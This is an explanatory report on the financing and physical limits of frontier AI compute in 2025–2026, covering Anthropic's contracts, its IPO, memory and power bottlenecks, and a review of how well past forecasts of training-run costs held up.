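OpenAI and Anthropic could not have built comparable data centers from their own cash. OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 showed revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, with nearly half of the costs going to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Renting avoids the purchase price, but suppliers want customers to commit to several years of payments before they build. Anthropic's commitments came to about $895 billion in its amended filing, according to Hindustan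 Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). About $70 billion of that was due within a year, and Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments.

Many of these contracts are hard to cancel. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic has committed to $161 billion of leases with the chip designer Broadcom and at least $110 billion of purchases from Amazon, and it can cancel them only if the supplier fails to deliver or breaks the contract. Its deal with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, is easier to end because either side can do so on 90 days' notice from early 2027. Anthropic would still owe the fixed payments if its revenue stopped growing.

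Selling shares covers part of the cost. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering in November 2026, more than the $75 billion SpaceX had initially raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised another $26 billion privately from companies including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Amazon. All six are also its suppliers, so some of their investment will return to them as payments for compute. This makes it easier for Anthropic to raise money, but the suppliers risk losing both their investment and their sales to Anthropic if it gets into difficulty.

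Together, the two sums would pay for about two and two-thirds years of compute at the spending rate of the third quarter of 2026, or much less if spending keeps growing fourfold a year. After studying Anthropic's plans, Epoch AI nevertheless concluded in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute.

### What money cannot buy quickly

Anthropic usually reserves computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. When customers wanted more in the third quarter of 2026, it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at significantly higher prices than it pays under its long-term contracts, Hindustan Times reports. Some accounts say the $5 billion was its total compute spending for the quarter. A buyer who needs capacity quickly can thus outbid others for existing chips, but getting new chips takes longer.

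According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, AI chip production in 2025 was limited by the supply of high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging (the process that joins the memory to the processor), not by the supply of processors. By 2026 this memory made up 63% of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Three companies supply most of the world's memory chips, and New Kerala's *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026) reports that tight supply has given them unprecedented power over prices. Component shortages may also delay DeepSeek's planned order for Huawei chips.

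A finished chip needs a data center with enough electricity, and new sites may have to wait for grid connections, transmission lines or additional power stations. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered all six regional grid operators it oversees to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centers and other large users, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). Anthropic has promised to pay for the grid upgrades its data centers need and to bring new power generation online.

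xAI avoided part of the wait by powering Colossus, its data center in Memphis, mainly with mobile gas turbines while it trained Grok 4. If the run took 102 days, its 310 gigawatt-hours correspond to an average of about 126 megawatts. It is much harder to do this for a site of one gigawatt.

Leading laboratories have expanded their computing capacity faster than the supply of chips has grown, partly by taking a larger share of that supply. Epoch AI points out that this cannot continue for long. Once a few laboratories use most of the world's AI compute, their capacity can grow only as fast as total production. Faster growth would then require capital spending to accelerate from a level already approaching $1 trillion a year.

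### How the old forecasts turned out

In 2022, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) projected the cost of the largest training runs if their compute kept doubling every 3.4 months, the rate OpenAI had found for 2012 to 2018. If the price of computing stayed the same, one run would cost as much as the US economy produces in a year by June 2026. If compute per dollar doubled every two years, the date would move only to May 2027.

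The estimated cost of Grok 4 is less than a fifty-thousandth of US output. But CSET presented the calculation as proof that training compute could not keep doubling every 3.4 months, and it correctly thought the trend might already have broken, because GPT-3 had used less compute than the trend predicted. That trend amounted to growth of more than elevenfold a year, while Epoch AI estimates that compute for language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Compute rose about 1,600-fold between GPT-3 and Grok 4, whereas the old trend would have produced a rise of about 300,000-fold.

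CSET's predictions of what would follow were less accurate. It expected costs, chip shortages and the difficulty of coordinating many processors to push developers towards better methods and away from record amounts of compute. Developers improved their methods but also kept increasing compute. CSET's estimate for GPT-4 was closer, even though it wrongly assumed the model had 17.5 trillion parameters. It put the cost at $200 million and the compute at at least 450,000 petaflop/s-days, while a later estimate put the compute at 243,000 petaflop/s-days.

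Dario Amodei predicted faster growth in training costs than the record supports. Cottier and colleagues cite his 2024 prediction that developers would spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year and up to $10 billion within two years. GPT-4.5, the most expensive run of 2024 with a public estimate, probably cost about $390 million, although the uncertainty range includes $1 billion. The $10 billion forecast looks too high for the final training run of a model released by late 2026. Such a run would take 40% of OpenAI's R&D compute for a year if half of the $50 billion in compute spending goes to R&D. The forecast would have been good for a laboratory's total yearly spending on R&D compute, because OpenAI was already expected to spend about $9 billion on it in 2025.

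Cottier and colleagues more cautiously projected a $1 billion run by the start of 2027, counting hardware value and electricity. Their trend implies about $310 million for July 2025, and the same method gives roughly $350 million for Grok 4. If costs kept growing 2.4-fold a year from Grok 4's level, the largest run would reach about $1.3 billion by January 2027. The projection is therefore plausible, but it covered publicly announced models, and by November 2026 none had a public cost estimate near $1 billion. A laboratory may have trained a model at that cost without disclosing enough for outsiders to tell.
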